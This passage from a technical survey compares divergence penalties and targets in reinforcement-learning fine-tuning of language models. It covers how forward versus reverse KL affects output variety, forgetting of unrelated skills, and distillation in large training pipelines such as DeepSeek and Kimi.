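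The chemistry experiments added MARA to REINVENT, an RL method for designing drug molecules, on two tasks with five seeds each. MARA found about 4% more unique molecules above a reward of 0.80 and 11% to 12% more above 0.85. It also needed up to 11% fewer reward evaluations to find high-scoring molecules. The extra molecules came mostly from the same families, since the number of structurally different groups did not rise and on one task fell from 67 to 59, with a standard deviation of 8 for MARA.

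### Adding a forward-KL penalty to a reward

A developer who wants to cover more answers might keep the reward and replace the usual penalty with β·KL(a||π). As noted earlier, this changes the target and does not fit the tilted one by forward KL. The update is

E_π[(r(x) + β·a(x)/π(x))·∇log π(x)]

This update does not divide the reward by π(x), whereas the multiplier in DPG is p(x)/π(x). For the two updates to agree, the target p(x) would have to be proportional to π(x)·r(x) + β·a(x), up to a baseline, and would change whenever the policy did. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed target makes the updates agree unless the reward is constant.

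The penalty also favors keeping all of the reference model's behavior, including its mistakes. If a failing answer had a probability of 0.5 before training and has a probability of 0.001 now, the penalty at β = 0.01 gives it a weight of 5, which is more than a correct answer gets from its reward. DPG with a filtered target gives the failing answer a weight of zero.

At the optimum, two answers with equal rewards again keep their 100-to-1 ratio. When rewards differ, the forward penalty changes the ratio much less than the reverse penalty does. With two equally likely answers, a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, the optimal ratio is 200 to 1 under the forward penalty, compared with 2.7 × 10⁴³ to 1 under the reverse. The worse answer's probability still falls from 50% to about 0.5% under the forward penalty.

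### Rehearsing answers the model already gets right

*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest gains from changing the penalty. Its method, DPH-RL, samples eight answers to each training question from the model before training it. Questions that the model nearly always answers correctly form an easier set, and the rest form a harder one. On the harder set, training maximizes reward with no penalty. On the easier set, the model gets no reward and trains on its own stored correct answers, with either a forward-KL loss (ordinary supervised training) or a Jensen–Shannon loss.

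Li, Zhou and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write SQL database queries, using questions from the Bird dataset. Spider is a second SQL dataset, used only for testing. Pass@1 here is greedy accuracy, measured from one attempt that always takes the most likely token. The last column averages pass@k (k from 8 to 64) over six mathematics benchmarks after the SQL training. DAPO is a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty. The rows with a value of α use divergences that lie between the forward and reverse KL, computed on the stored answers. The paper's α scale runs in the opposite direction from the one used here, so the table converts its values.

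| Method | Bird: greedy | Bird: pass@16 | Spider: greedy | Spider: pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| DAPO | 60.0 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| Reverse-KL penalty | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| DPH-RL, α = 0.8 | 60.1 | 69.1 | 75.4 | 80.1 | 57.9 |
| DPH-RL, α = 0.5 | 60.8 | 69.8 | 75.2 | 82.5 | 56.6 |
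| DPH-RL, α = 0.2 | 60.5 | 70.4 | 75.8 | 83.6 | 58.8 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

Forward KL and the reverse-KL penalty perform almost equally on Bird, and the large differences appear on data outside the training set. Li, Zhou and colleagues also report that models trained with reverse KL or no penalty still solved only about 85% of the problems the model could solve before this training. After mathematics training with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average pass@k was 70.4 with forward KL and 68.0 with the reverse-KL penalty, and pass@1 was 41.4 and 40.6, respectively.

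The reverse-KL and DPH-RL runs differ in more than the divergence. The reverse-KL run applied its penalty to every question, on answers from the current policy, while DPH-RL used stored correct answers to easy questions. The Jensen–Shannon loss had a weight of 0.2, compared with 0.01 for the reverse-KL penalty. At a weight of 0.01, the Jensen–Shannon run's pass@16 on Spider was only 80.8. The choice of questions that receive the loss also affects the results. When Li, Zhou and colleagues put all questions in both sets, pass@16 rose to 76.6 on Bird and 90.3 on Spider, but greedy accuracy on Bird fell to 57.4, below GRPO's.

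The α rows are a better test, since they use the same stored answers and the same weight of 0.01 as the forward-KL run. Spider pass@16 rises steadily from 80.1 to 85.7 as the divergence approaches forward KL, with no loss of greedy accuracy. However, when a stored answer still has its original probability, the α losses leave it unchanged, whereas forward KL keeps making it more likely, so some of forward KL's advantage may come from more rehearsal.

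### What the usual penalty computes

In contrast to these results, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* reports an advantage for reverse KL. With one common KL estimator, average pass@16 over six mathematics benchmarks was 52.4 for a reverse-KL penalty and 47.8 for a forward-KL one, and reverse KL led on five of the six. Pass@16 rewards coverage, so a trade of precision for variety does not fully explain the forward penalty's lower score. The paper's explanation is that forward KL kept entropy higher than is useful for mathematics.

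The two studies can both be right, because a forward-KL penalty estimated from the policy's own samples rarely includes answers the policy has become unlikely to produce, while stored answers do include them. The *Future-KL* comparison is also fragile, since subtracting a rough baseline, which should only affect noise, lowered the reverse-KL average to 47.9 and the forward-KL average to 46.4.

The same study identifies a problem with most experiments on penalized GRPO. Many implementations add a penalty to the loss of each token, and the most common choice is an estimator called k3, equal to u − log u − 1, where u is the token's reference probability divided by its current probability. The gradient of this expression is (1 − u)·∇log π. Averaged over tokens sampled from the policy, the first part vanishes and the rest is

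−Σ a·∇log π = ∇KL(a||π)

So the k3 penalty estimates reverse KL, but its gradient at each token follows that of forward KL. Li, Zhou and colleagues say their reverse-KL baseline is consistent with the standard GRPO implementation. If that baseline used k3, their experiment compared two kinds of forward KL.

A per-token loss also ignores how an early token changes the penalties of later ones. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* accounts for this by penalizing each token for the log-ratios of all the tokens that follow. On a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, this raised average pass@16 to 72.6, compared with 61.8 for the usual penalty and 64.6 for no penalty. On a 4-billion-parameter model, it scored slightly lower than the usual penalty, 66.6 against 68.3. The gain on the larger model exceeds most differences researchers have attributed to the choice of divergence, even though the nominal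 target and divergence stayed the same.

### A limit on fixed penalties

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, define a strategy as a group of answers that training updates tend to raise or lower together. They prove that no fixed KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty can always preserve several strategies. If each strategy has a fixed average reward, and the gap in reward between the best and the second best is large enough relative to β, the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on the best one.

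The limit applies to both directions of KL, but at different strengths. If two strategies start out equally likely, a reverse-KL penalty lets the policy put 99% of its probability on the higher-reward one once the reward gap exceeds 4.6β. With a forward-KL penalty, the gap must exceed 49.5β. At a reward gap of 0.1, preventing this concentration therefore requires β above about 0.022 with reverse KL, but only about 0.002 with forward KL.

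This result is consistent with the earlier finding that a 0/1 reward preserves proportions among correct answers, because the two cases differ in what the policy can change. Suppose the reference model uses strategies A and B equally often, and A succeeds in 90% of attempts and B in 80%. The filtered target gives A 53% of its probability and B 47%. Suppose also that the policy can choose how often to use each strategy but cannot make either one more reliable. With β = 0.001, the best such policy under the penalized objective favors A by exp(100) to 1, because the success rates act as graded rewards. Fitting the same filtered target by forward KL gives 53% and 47%, but the success rate is 85% instead of 90%.

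As in Dymetman's five-output example, the divergence causes the collapse, but only because the policy cannot match the target.

Huang, Xu and Li found that accuracy eventually dropped sharply in GRPO runs with and without KL or Jensen–Shannon penalties. Their method, Mesh Learning, has another model suggest four approaches to each training problem. It then adds a term that favors approaches whose correct answers have gained the least probability relative to the reference model. On the 2026 AIME, Qwen3-4B scored 56.7% with Mesh Learning, 43.3% with GRPO (with or without a KL penalty) and 40.0% with a Jensen–Shannon penalty. The suggestions alone brought little or no improvement.

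The added term is smallest when the probabilities of correct answers from all four approaches have grown by the same factor. A filtered target also scales them equally, since it multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1/Z. Mesh Learning's success is therefore a reason to enforce the original proportions among approaches more firmly rather than replace them.

### Dividing rewards by how often an outcome occurs

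Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace collapse to the average reward itself. An outcome that occurs more often receives more updates, so it pulls ahead of equally good ones. For a policy with one adjustable score per outcome, they show that

d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i·A_i − p_j·A_j

where p_i is the current probability of outcome i and A_i is its reward minus the average. Take two valid outputs with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 and one invalid output with 0.6. Following the equation until 99% of outputs are valid changes the ratio between the valid ones from 3 to 1 to about 24 to 1. This happens with exact gradients and equal rewards.

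Sinha and colleagues overstate the case when they call this inevitable under any optimization algorithm. A natural-gradient update, which changes each log-probability in proportion to its A_i, would leave the ratio at 3 to 1. A KL penalty also gives the objective a unique optimum, though a weak penalty may barely slow the drift.

Their correction, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the outcome's current probability. In practice they estimate that probability from the outcome's frequency among the answers sampled for a prompt, which requires a way to tell when two answers have the same outcome. The corrected update is

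E_p[(r/p)·∇log p] = Σ r·∇log p

Inverse probability scaling gives the same update, up to a constant factor, as DPG with a target proportional to reward. It therefore changes both the target and the divergence, so we can't tell from its results which change helped.

On a two-dimensional grid with several equally good regions, GRPO and FlowRL both concentrated on one region, while the corrected GRPO covered them all. Its distance from the reward-proportional distribution was 0.003, compared with 0.028 for the others. In four dimensions the improvement was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037. *SAGE* instead adjusts the target's reference distribution to favor less common lines of reasoning where the model is uncertain.

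### Varying the target and the divergence together

The f-DPG and Lean experiments varied the divergence while keeping the target fixed, and runs with divergences near reverse KL often lost variety. MARA changed only the algorithm's reward, and variety increased. The divergence and the reward can therefore both affect variety, but these experiments don't measure how much each contributes in the same setting.

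*MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a joint test. It trained Qwen3-4B to distribute its answers over five categories, using either a uniform target or one that split the probability evenly among three categories and excluded the other two. It fitted each target with forward KL, reverse KL, Jensen–Shannon divergence and squared error, with three seeds per setting.

When the task was only to pick one of five equally correct options, forward KL came closest to the target on every measure, including reverse KL. The researchers then added a reward for correctness and used new categories, which were the language of a mathematical solution or the programming language of a program. Reverse KL fit best in five of these six cases. One reason may be that reverse KL penalizes answers in an excluded category much more heavily than forward KL. The correctness reward also favors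 the languages in which the model does best, and the same nominal weight may not counteract this equally under each divergence.

Having a target mattered more than the divergence used to fit it. Training on correctness alone concentrated solutions in Chinese on one mathematics dataset, in Spanish on another, and in Python for programming. Every run with a uniform target ended closer to uniform than the best correctness-only run, but pass@1 was 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points lower. The targets cover only five categories, and Kulkarni and colleagues did not measure variety within a category.

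A decisive experiment could extend the task of writing 1 or 2. Suppose that before fine-tuning, the model writes 1 in 90% of its valid answers. Researchers could train it toward either that 90–10 split or an even split, and for each target compare a divergence near forward KL with one near reverse KL, using the full gradient and many seeds. If the target explains the loss of variety, runs with both divergences should end near the target split. If the divergence or the path of training explains it, runs near reverse KL should often settle on a single number under both targets. Researchers would then need to repeat the experiment on a harder task, such as proofs with several known approaches, because a model can easily match a distribution over two numbers but may be unable to match one over proofs.

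## What each method makes a model forget

A model can give varied answers on its new task and still have lost unrelated skills. DPG minimizes forward KL, and the titles of two DPG papers describe it as avoiding "catastrophic forgetting". Later studies find that supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which also minimizes forward KL, makes a model forget more than RL does. The later studies measure a different kind of forgetting, and SFT is less similar to DPG than their shared use of forward KL suggests.

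### Drift on the task and lost skills elsewhere

Korbak and colleagues use "catastrophic forgetting" to mean the loss of a model's original distribution. Their example is a model trained to avoid toxic text that ends up producing only one sequence, harmless but nonsensical. Their five metrics, from constraint satisfaction to Self-BLEU, all measure the model's performance on the task it has just learned. By these metrics, DPG usually stayed closer to GPT-2 than PPO did. In most later work, forgetting means lower scores on tasks that training did not include, as when a model learns chemistry and gets worse at writing code.

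Low drift on the trained task does not rule out such a loss. The DPG papers measure drift as KL(π||a), which averages over the policy's own outputs. Suppose one in a thousand of GPT-2's texts is a recipe, and the policy stops writing recipes but changes nothing else. The drift is −log 0.999, or about 0.001, whereas the reversed divergence KL(a||π) is infinite. For models that answer prompts, drift measured on the training task's prompts also misses changes on all other prompts. A T5 model that keeps its French BLEU score while learning to write numbers as digits can still translate into French, but the score doesn't measure whether it can still translate into German.

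### Supervised fine-tuning against on-policy RL

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared SFT with GRPO, using a 0/1 reward and no KL penalty for GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. The SFT answers came from other models, such as DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. After training, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks of abilities such as general knowledge, commonsense reasoning and coding.

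The balance between learning and forgetting depends on the training settings, so Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models and compared each method's best trade-offs. Models trained with GRPO improved on the new task while their benchmark scores hardly changed. SFT also improved performance on the new task, but benchmark scores clearly fell, most of all in mathematics, where even a small gain came with a large drop. They repeated the SFT runs on chemistry using models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and found the same trade-off.

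Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a similar pattern in four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one of three tasks: IFEval (instructions with checkable requirements), MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) or Countdown (combining given numbers to reach a target). They then tested it on the other two, on the MATH dataset and on two safety benchmarks. The answers used for SFT came from Llama-3.3-70B. The table shows the gain on the trained task and the average drop on the others, in percentage points, where a negative drop is an improvement.

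| Model | Trained on | SFT: gain | SFT: drop | REINFORCE: gain | REINFORCE: drop | GRPO: gain | GRPO: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 17.8 | 7.7 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 8.6 | −0.1 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 7.5 | −0.8 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
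| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 6.4 | −0.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 11.9 | −0.1 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Chen and colleagues also compared the models' chat answers with GPT-4's. Llama 3.1 8B won 41.6% of these comparisons before training, 42.0% after RL on Countdown and 0.0% after SFT on Countdown. The score of zero suggests that the model had started answering every request as if it were a number puzzle. This change may be easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge. Earlier work cited in the paper found that a little retraining or a well-chosen prompt can restore abilities that seemed lost.

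Both teams then looked for the part of RL that prevents forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues ran REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, so the model learned only from its correct answers. It forgot about as little as a model trained with GRPO. SimPO, which learns from stored correct and incorrect answers, behaved like SFT, so learning from mistakes does not explain the protection. Chen and colleagues removed GRPO's KL penalty, which made little difference except for Llama models trained on IFEval. The remaining explanation is that RL trains on samples from the current policy.

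These scores measure accuracy, not coverage. In SQL experiments by Li, Zhou and colleagues, GRPO lowered pass@k on mathematics, so sampling from the current policy does not always preserve coverage on an unrelated skill.

### Drift as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues propose that forgetting depends on KL(a||π), measured on the new task. To test this over many runs, they trained a small network to recognize items of clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones, counting any even label as correct for an even digit. They then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at clothing. Across about 500 training runs and checkpoints per method, a quadratic curve in KL(a||π) explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% in their language models. In the digit task, KL(π||a), the direction that the DPG papers report, explained 93%, while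 measures of weight change explained at most 58%. DPG's low drift on GPT-2 is therefore indirect evidence that other skills survived.

Other studies find a weaker link. Across the runs that Chen and colleagues measured, the correlation between KL(a||π) and forgetting was 0.52, which corresponds to 27% of the variation in forgetting. Pooling the tasks probably weakens the correlation, because the KL of a whole answer grows with its length. On Countdown, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained with GRPO reached a KL of 70.6 and lost nothing, while on MMLU a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with SFT reached a KL of 9.2 and lost 11.9 points.

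*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) measured drift differently in a small experiment. An SFT run and a run that distilled a teacher on the model's own outputs had almost identical drift, but their retention ratios were 0.83 and 0.95, respectively. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also concludes that output drift does not fully predict forgetting. In its experiments on Qwen2.5-3B, RL learned more slowly than SFT but preserved more of the attention-head circuits behind earlier skills.

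### Forward KL with the closest correct target

On the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues also tested SFT with an ideal teacher. They drew labels from the distribution that is always correct and otherwise as close as possible to the original network, which is the filtered target a(x)·b(x)/Z. (Their appendix minimizes KL(a||q), which is infinite for every always-correct q if the original network ever errs. Their proof uses KL(q||a), which gives the filtered target.) Training on samples from the filtered target is forward-KL training on DPG's target, without importance weights. This "oracle SFT" had a better trade-off than every other method, including RL. Forward KL can therefore preserve a model well when it has a suitable target.

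The contrast between a forward-KL SFT and a reverse-KL RL is also less clear than it looks. With a 0/1 reward and a pass rate of s, the policy gradient is

∇E_π[b(x)] = −s·∇KL(π_valid||π)

where π_valid is the current policy restricted to its correct outputs, treated as a constant. Each REINFORCE step is thus a forward-KL step toward the policy's own successes. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, repeating such steps leads to the correct distribution closest to the original model. The proof assumes that each update fits the policy almost completely to its current successes, which ordinary small gradient steps do not do.

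In the earlier example, the original model gave two correct outputs probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, so the filtered target has a drift KL(π||a) of log(1/0.4), or 0.92. The policy trained by policy gradient, which became about 24 times as likely to give the first output as the second, has a drift of 1.02. SFT on a teacher that always gives the rarer correct output has a drift of log(1/0.1), or 2.30. RL ends up near the closest correct distribution without reaching it, which fits the ranking in the digit experiment.

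### A model with two modes

Chen and colleagues suggest another reason for RL's advantage, based on a simulation in which one bell curve represents old knowledge and another represents the new task. When the policy was a single curve, learning 90% of the new task meant it lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old curve under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. When the policy had two curves, one of them already near the old knowledge, it lost 0.12 under forward KL and almost none under reverse KL. Reverse KL could leave that curve in place and move the other one. But the policy began to forget under reverse KL too when the new task was far from both of its curves.

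Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, analyze this setup mathematically. In the simplest case, the old and new behaviors never produce the same output, and the model already performs both perfectly. Let w be the share of its outputs that show the old behavior. SFT on new data alone minimizes

KL(new||π) = log(1/(1 − w))

which is smallest at w = 0. At w = 0.75 the loss is 1.39, and the only way to bring it to zero is to abandon the old behavior.

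If a share v of the training data shows the old behavior, the two divergences become

Forward KL: v·log(v/w) + (1 − v)·log((1 − v)/(1 − w))

Reverse KL: w·log(w/v) + (1 − w)·log((1 − w)/(1 − v))

Forward and reverse KL are both zero at w = v, so minimizing either one keeps exactly the target's share of the old behavior. The paper's main contrast is between forward KL with a target of new data only and reverse KL with a target that contains both behaviors, so the target changes along with the divergence. When the target is the new behavior alone, reverse KL, like forward KL, is zero only at w = 0. How much of the old behavior survives at the optimum therefore depends only on the target.

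The target defined by a reward does not necessarily preserve the old behavior. Suppose the old behavior has a 75% share under the reference model (w = 0.75), and the reward is 0 for old behavior and 1 for new. Under the tilted target, the old share is 52% at a penalty strength of β = 1 but only 0.014% at β = 0.1.

The divergence does matter during training. For two bell curves of equal width, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove that a reverse-KL update barely moves an old curve that is already in the right place. Their bound contains the factor exp(−δ²/8), where δ is the distance between the target's curves in standard deviations. This factor is 0.14 at a distance of 4 and 0.0003 at 8. Sampling can still cause problems, because about half of 64-sample batches miss a behavior that makes up 1% of outputs, as in the three-output example. Replaying old examples as 10% of the samples reduces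 the share of batches that miss it to 0.06%, and importance weights of at most 1.11 keep the objective unchanged.

Replay works differently in SFT because adding old examples to the data changes the target itself. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replaying pre-training data greatly reduced forgetting, and that penalizing KL divergence on the replayed data worked better than ordinary next-word training on it.

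The two-mode model leaves out prompts, which limits how far it applies to chat models. It suits GPT-2 writing without a prompt, where recipes and news reports compete for the same total probability. In a chat model, the prompt determines whether chemistry or code is needed, so learning one doesn't require giving up the other. Any interference between them comes from shared weights, and gentler training might avoid it.

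### Lower learning rates and smaller batches

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) tested gentler training on settings from earlier studies, including the worst case in the table above, Llama 3.1 8B trained on MMLU. With a different learning rate and batch size, SFT in that case gained as much as GRPO and lost essentially nothing on other tasks.

Of two SFT runs with Qwen2.5-7B on a tool-use task, the one with the lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 points lower on the new task, about one question in 97, but 9.27 points higher on earlier skills. A developer who chose between the models by new-task score alone would have picked the one that forgot more. The same can happen with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), in which the model learns on its own outputs from a copy of itself that has seen a demonstration. SDFT was less sensitive to these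 settings than SFT, but it was still necessary to check earlier skills.

These results weaken the claim that SFT causes forgetting because its data comes from outside the model, but they don't overturn every comparison. The tool-use setting comes from a later study by Shenfeld's group, and *RL's Razor* had already compared methods over a range of training settings, though with no SFT learning rate below 0.00001 for language models. Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate for SFT on the model's own answers. It reduced forgetting but did not reach the same accuracy, even with more epochs. Joshi and colleagues chose their main settings by scores on nine categories of earlier skills and reported results on separate questions from the same categories, so skills outside those categories could still have suffered.

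### Where the target and the samples come from

The SFT runs in the table differ from DPG in both their target and the source of their samples. They fitted answers collected in advance from another model. DPG's target is the reference model reweighted by a test or reward, and its samples come from the policy or a recent copy. The findings of Chen and colleagues may therefore not conflict with the DPG papers. They seem to because the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains them by the direction of KL divergence. The next table separates the effects of target and sample source and gives the evidence on skills outside the trained task.

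| | Samples from the current policy or a recent copy | Samples collected before training |
|---|---|---|
| Target contains the original model's behavior | KL-penalized RL: usually little forgetting. DPG and its generalizations: one partial test | Oracle SFT: very little forgetting, in the digit task. SFT on the original model's correct answers: severe forgetting. SFT with replay: much less forgetting than without it |
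| Target has no such term | GRPO and REINFORCE without a penalty, SFT on regularly refreshed answers: usually little forgetting. SDFT: little at suitable settings | SFT on another model's answers: often severe forgetting, but little at gentler settings. SimPO: similar to SFT |

RL without a penalty still starts at the original model and reweights that model's outputs, which may be why adding a penalty changed so little. For SFT on another model's answers, the choice of teacher also matters. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used Qwen3-32B as the teacher and found much broader forgetting in Gemma-3-12B than in Qwen3-14B. After this training, Qwen3-14B even beat the RL models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. A method in *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) falls between the two rows because it fits stored data but uses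 a series of intermediate targets to limit drift at each step.

Results conflict on how much a model forgets when trained on stored samples from the original model's distribution. Chen and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt from the original model and trained on the correct ones. For each prompt, these answers are samples from the filtered target, as in oracle SFT. Yet after training on MMLU this way, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 when trained on answers from the 70-billion-parameter teacher and 0.3 when trained with GRPO.

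A high learning rate is one likely cause, since the small models used 0.0001 and a tenfold lower rate reduced forgetting. Another is overfitting to a fixed pool of answers. When Chen and colleagues generated new answers at the start of each epoch, SFT reached accuracy similar to or higher than it did with the teacher's answers, and it forgot little or nothing. The digit network chooses among only ten labels, so a sample of labels represents its target much better than five long answers represent a language model's target. In both cases, the filtered target covers only the training prompts and doesn't constrain answers to other prompts.

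One DPG study did measure a skill outside the training task. Go and colleagues used f-DPG to move a GPT-2 model trained on movie reviews back toward the original GPT-2, and the model recovered much of its ability to summarize news. But the target was the whole original model, with no new task to learn. To test whether DPG preserves old skills while teaching a new one, researchers could train copies of an instruction-following model on MMLU, one with DPG and one with GRPO, then run the benchmarks that Chen and colleagues used. Adding a copy trained with SFT on fresh samples from the original model's filtered distribution would separate the effect of the target from the effect of sampling from the current policy.

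## What large-scale training pipelines use instead

The DPG experiments used models with at most 7 billion parameters, while the largest open-weight models now have more than a trillion. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish little about the objectives they use to train their strongest models, so most public evidence on training at this size comes from developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi. These two have used GRPO, a squared-error loss and distillation from teacher models, and most of these methods also match a distribution in some form. Neither developer describes a training stage that uses DPG's own step, which fits an unnormalized reward-based target with importance weights.

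### A weak penalty and a moving reference

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes R1-Zero, a model trained with GRPO directly after pre-training. Programs checked its answers in mathematics, code and logic, and the KL penalty coefficient β was 0.001. Each training step used 16 answers to each of 32 questions, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer that was later raised to 65,536. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

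The penalty in R1-Zero's published objective is the k3 estimator, so on fresh samples its gradient follows KL(a||π) rather than KL(π||a). If the penalty applies to whole answers, as the formula is written, the optimum for a 0/1 reward gives each wrong answer probability β·a(x)/λ, with λ above 1. Wrong answers would then make up less than 0.1% of the output, so the target is almost the same as a with wrong answers filtered out.

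DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, so the 10,400-step run had 26 periods. If training with the usual reverse-KL penalty reached its optimum in every period, the target after k periods would be proportional to a(x)·exp(k·r(x)/β), where a is the initial reference model, r is the reward and β is the penalty coefficient. Training for k periods would therefore have the same effect as dividing β by k.

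In the ideal case, resets preserve the proportions among correct answers. Real training shifts them a little, and each reset makes the shift permanent. If two correct answers start at 3 to 1 and the ratio grows by 10% in each period between resets, it reaches about 36 to 1 after 26 periods. The penalty never measures more than 10% of growth, because it only covers the change since the last reset.

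*Scaling Up RL* (2025) combines a KL penalty with periodic resets of the reference policy to prevent the loss of entropy and keep long runs stable. The penalty slows the policy's drift between resets, and each reset lets the reward keep rising once the policy has moved far from the old reference. This is reasonable when the goal is accuracy, but it gives up the fixed target that DPG relies on.

### Rejection sampling and Kimi's squared loss

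DeepSeek trained the full R1 model in more stages than R1-Zero. After a first round of RL, it applied rejection sampling and supervised fine-tuning, then a second round of RL. When each answer either passes or fails a check, fine-tuning on the passing answers minimizes forward KL to a target distribution, which is the sampled model's distribution restricted to answers that pass. BOND, which Sessa and colleagues tested on Gemma 7B, also fits a target distribution, in this case that of the best of n samples.

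Kimi k1.5 and *Kimi K2* (2025), a model with 1 trillion parameters, came closer to explicit matching of a tilted target. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, analyze the method. Training proceeds in rounds, and each round takes the current policy π_t as its reference. The round's target is π_t(x)·exp(r(x)/β)/Z, so the exact loss would be the average over samples from π_t of

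½·(log(π(x)/π_t(x)) − r(x)/β + log Z)²

Kimi's training method is trajectory balance with a reference policy that changes every round. It replaces log Z with the average reward divided by β, which is accurate only when β is large.

For a question that the model answers correctly 10% of the time, with β = 0.1, the true log Z is 7.7 and the substitute is 1. One ideal round of training toward the exact target would make 99.96% of answers correct, while minimizing the modified loss would make about 75% correct. Xu and colleagues prove that the modified loss has the same optimum as a reward with two penalties, the usual KL and a χ² term that penalizes the square of π/π_t − 1. The χ² term discourages large changes to the policy, especially when most answers are wrong.

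The average-reward term is also much less noisy than the estimate of log Z it replaces. For each of 16 answers to that question, the other 15 are all wrong about 21% of the time, and both quantities are then 0. If one of the 15 is correct, the estimate of log Z rises to 7.3, but the average-reward term rises only to 0.67. In experiments on mathematics, Xu and colleagues found the modified loss more stable than fitting the exact target, and better than standard GRPO.

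### Distillation from specialist teachers

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the clearest case of distribution matching at very large scale. Its larger model has 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active per token. DeepSeek first trained specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, each with supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO. It then combined more than ten of them into one model by on-policy distillation, which replaced the mixed RL stage of its previous pipeline.

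In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and a teacher gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position. Training reduces the reverse KL from student to teacher. With teachers E_i and weights w_i that sum to 1, the loss is

Σ w_i·KL(π||E_i) = KL(π||p) + constant

where p is proportional to the product of the E_i(x)^w_i. The target is thus a weighted geometric mean of the teachers. If every teacher had reached the tilted target for its own reward r_i, from the same reference and with the same β, this mean would be the tilted target for the combined reward Σ w_i·r_i. DeepSeek's teachers need not meet these conditions, and in practice the mathematics teacher mainly guides mathematics prompts, the coding teacher coding prompts, and so on.

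A teacher is a much more convenient target than a reward formula because its probabilities already sum to 1, so there is no Z to estimate. It also scores every next token, whereas a reward-based target scores only finished answers. The work of building the target moves to an earlier stage, where GRPO trains the teacher.

Many systems compare the student's and teacher's probabilities only for the token the student wrote. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, this makes gradients noisy and training often unstable. DeepSeek therefore compares them for the entire vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. Storing all these probabilities would take too much space, so its system saves each teacher's final internal state and recomputes them when needed.

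For *Kimi K3* (2026), a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, Moonshot trained nine RL specialists and merged them by distillation, according to independent research notes on the model. Huang and colleagues report that Kimi K3 uses the sampled-token version of distillation. So the noise that led DeepSeek to avoid this less resource-intensive version does not rule it out at this scale. Huang and colleagues also name GLM-5 as a model that draws on on-policy distillation.

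DeepSeek's report presents distillation as a way to avoid the performance losses that mixed RL and weight merging often cause. However, the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) cites a comparison by Wu and colleagues in which all three methods, using the same specialists, had average scores within 1.4 points of each other. Scores on individual benchmarks differed by up to 8.6 points.

### Which divergence works for distillation

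Distillation allows researchers to compare divergences without importance weights on whole answers. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter student on the first 128 tokens of answers. With a 4-billion-parameter teacher and prefixes written by the student, average accuracy on MATH500 was 42.65% with reverse KL and 34.31% with forward KL. But pass@k was equal or lower with reverse KL, and its accuracy advantage did not reliably persist after later RL. The forward-KL student was a more dependable starting point for RL.

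*Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) found a larger difference on a 1.5-billion-parameter student. Forward KL collapsed, Jensen–Shannon was moderately stable, and reverse KL did best. According to the paper, this is because forward KL forces the student to cover everything the teacher might write next, even after a prefix the teacher would rarely produce.

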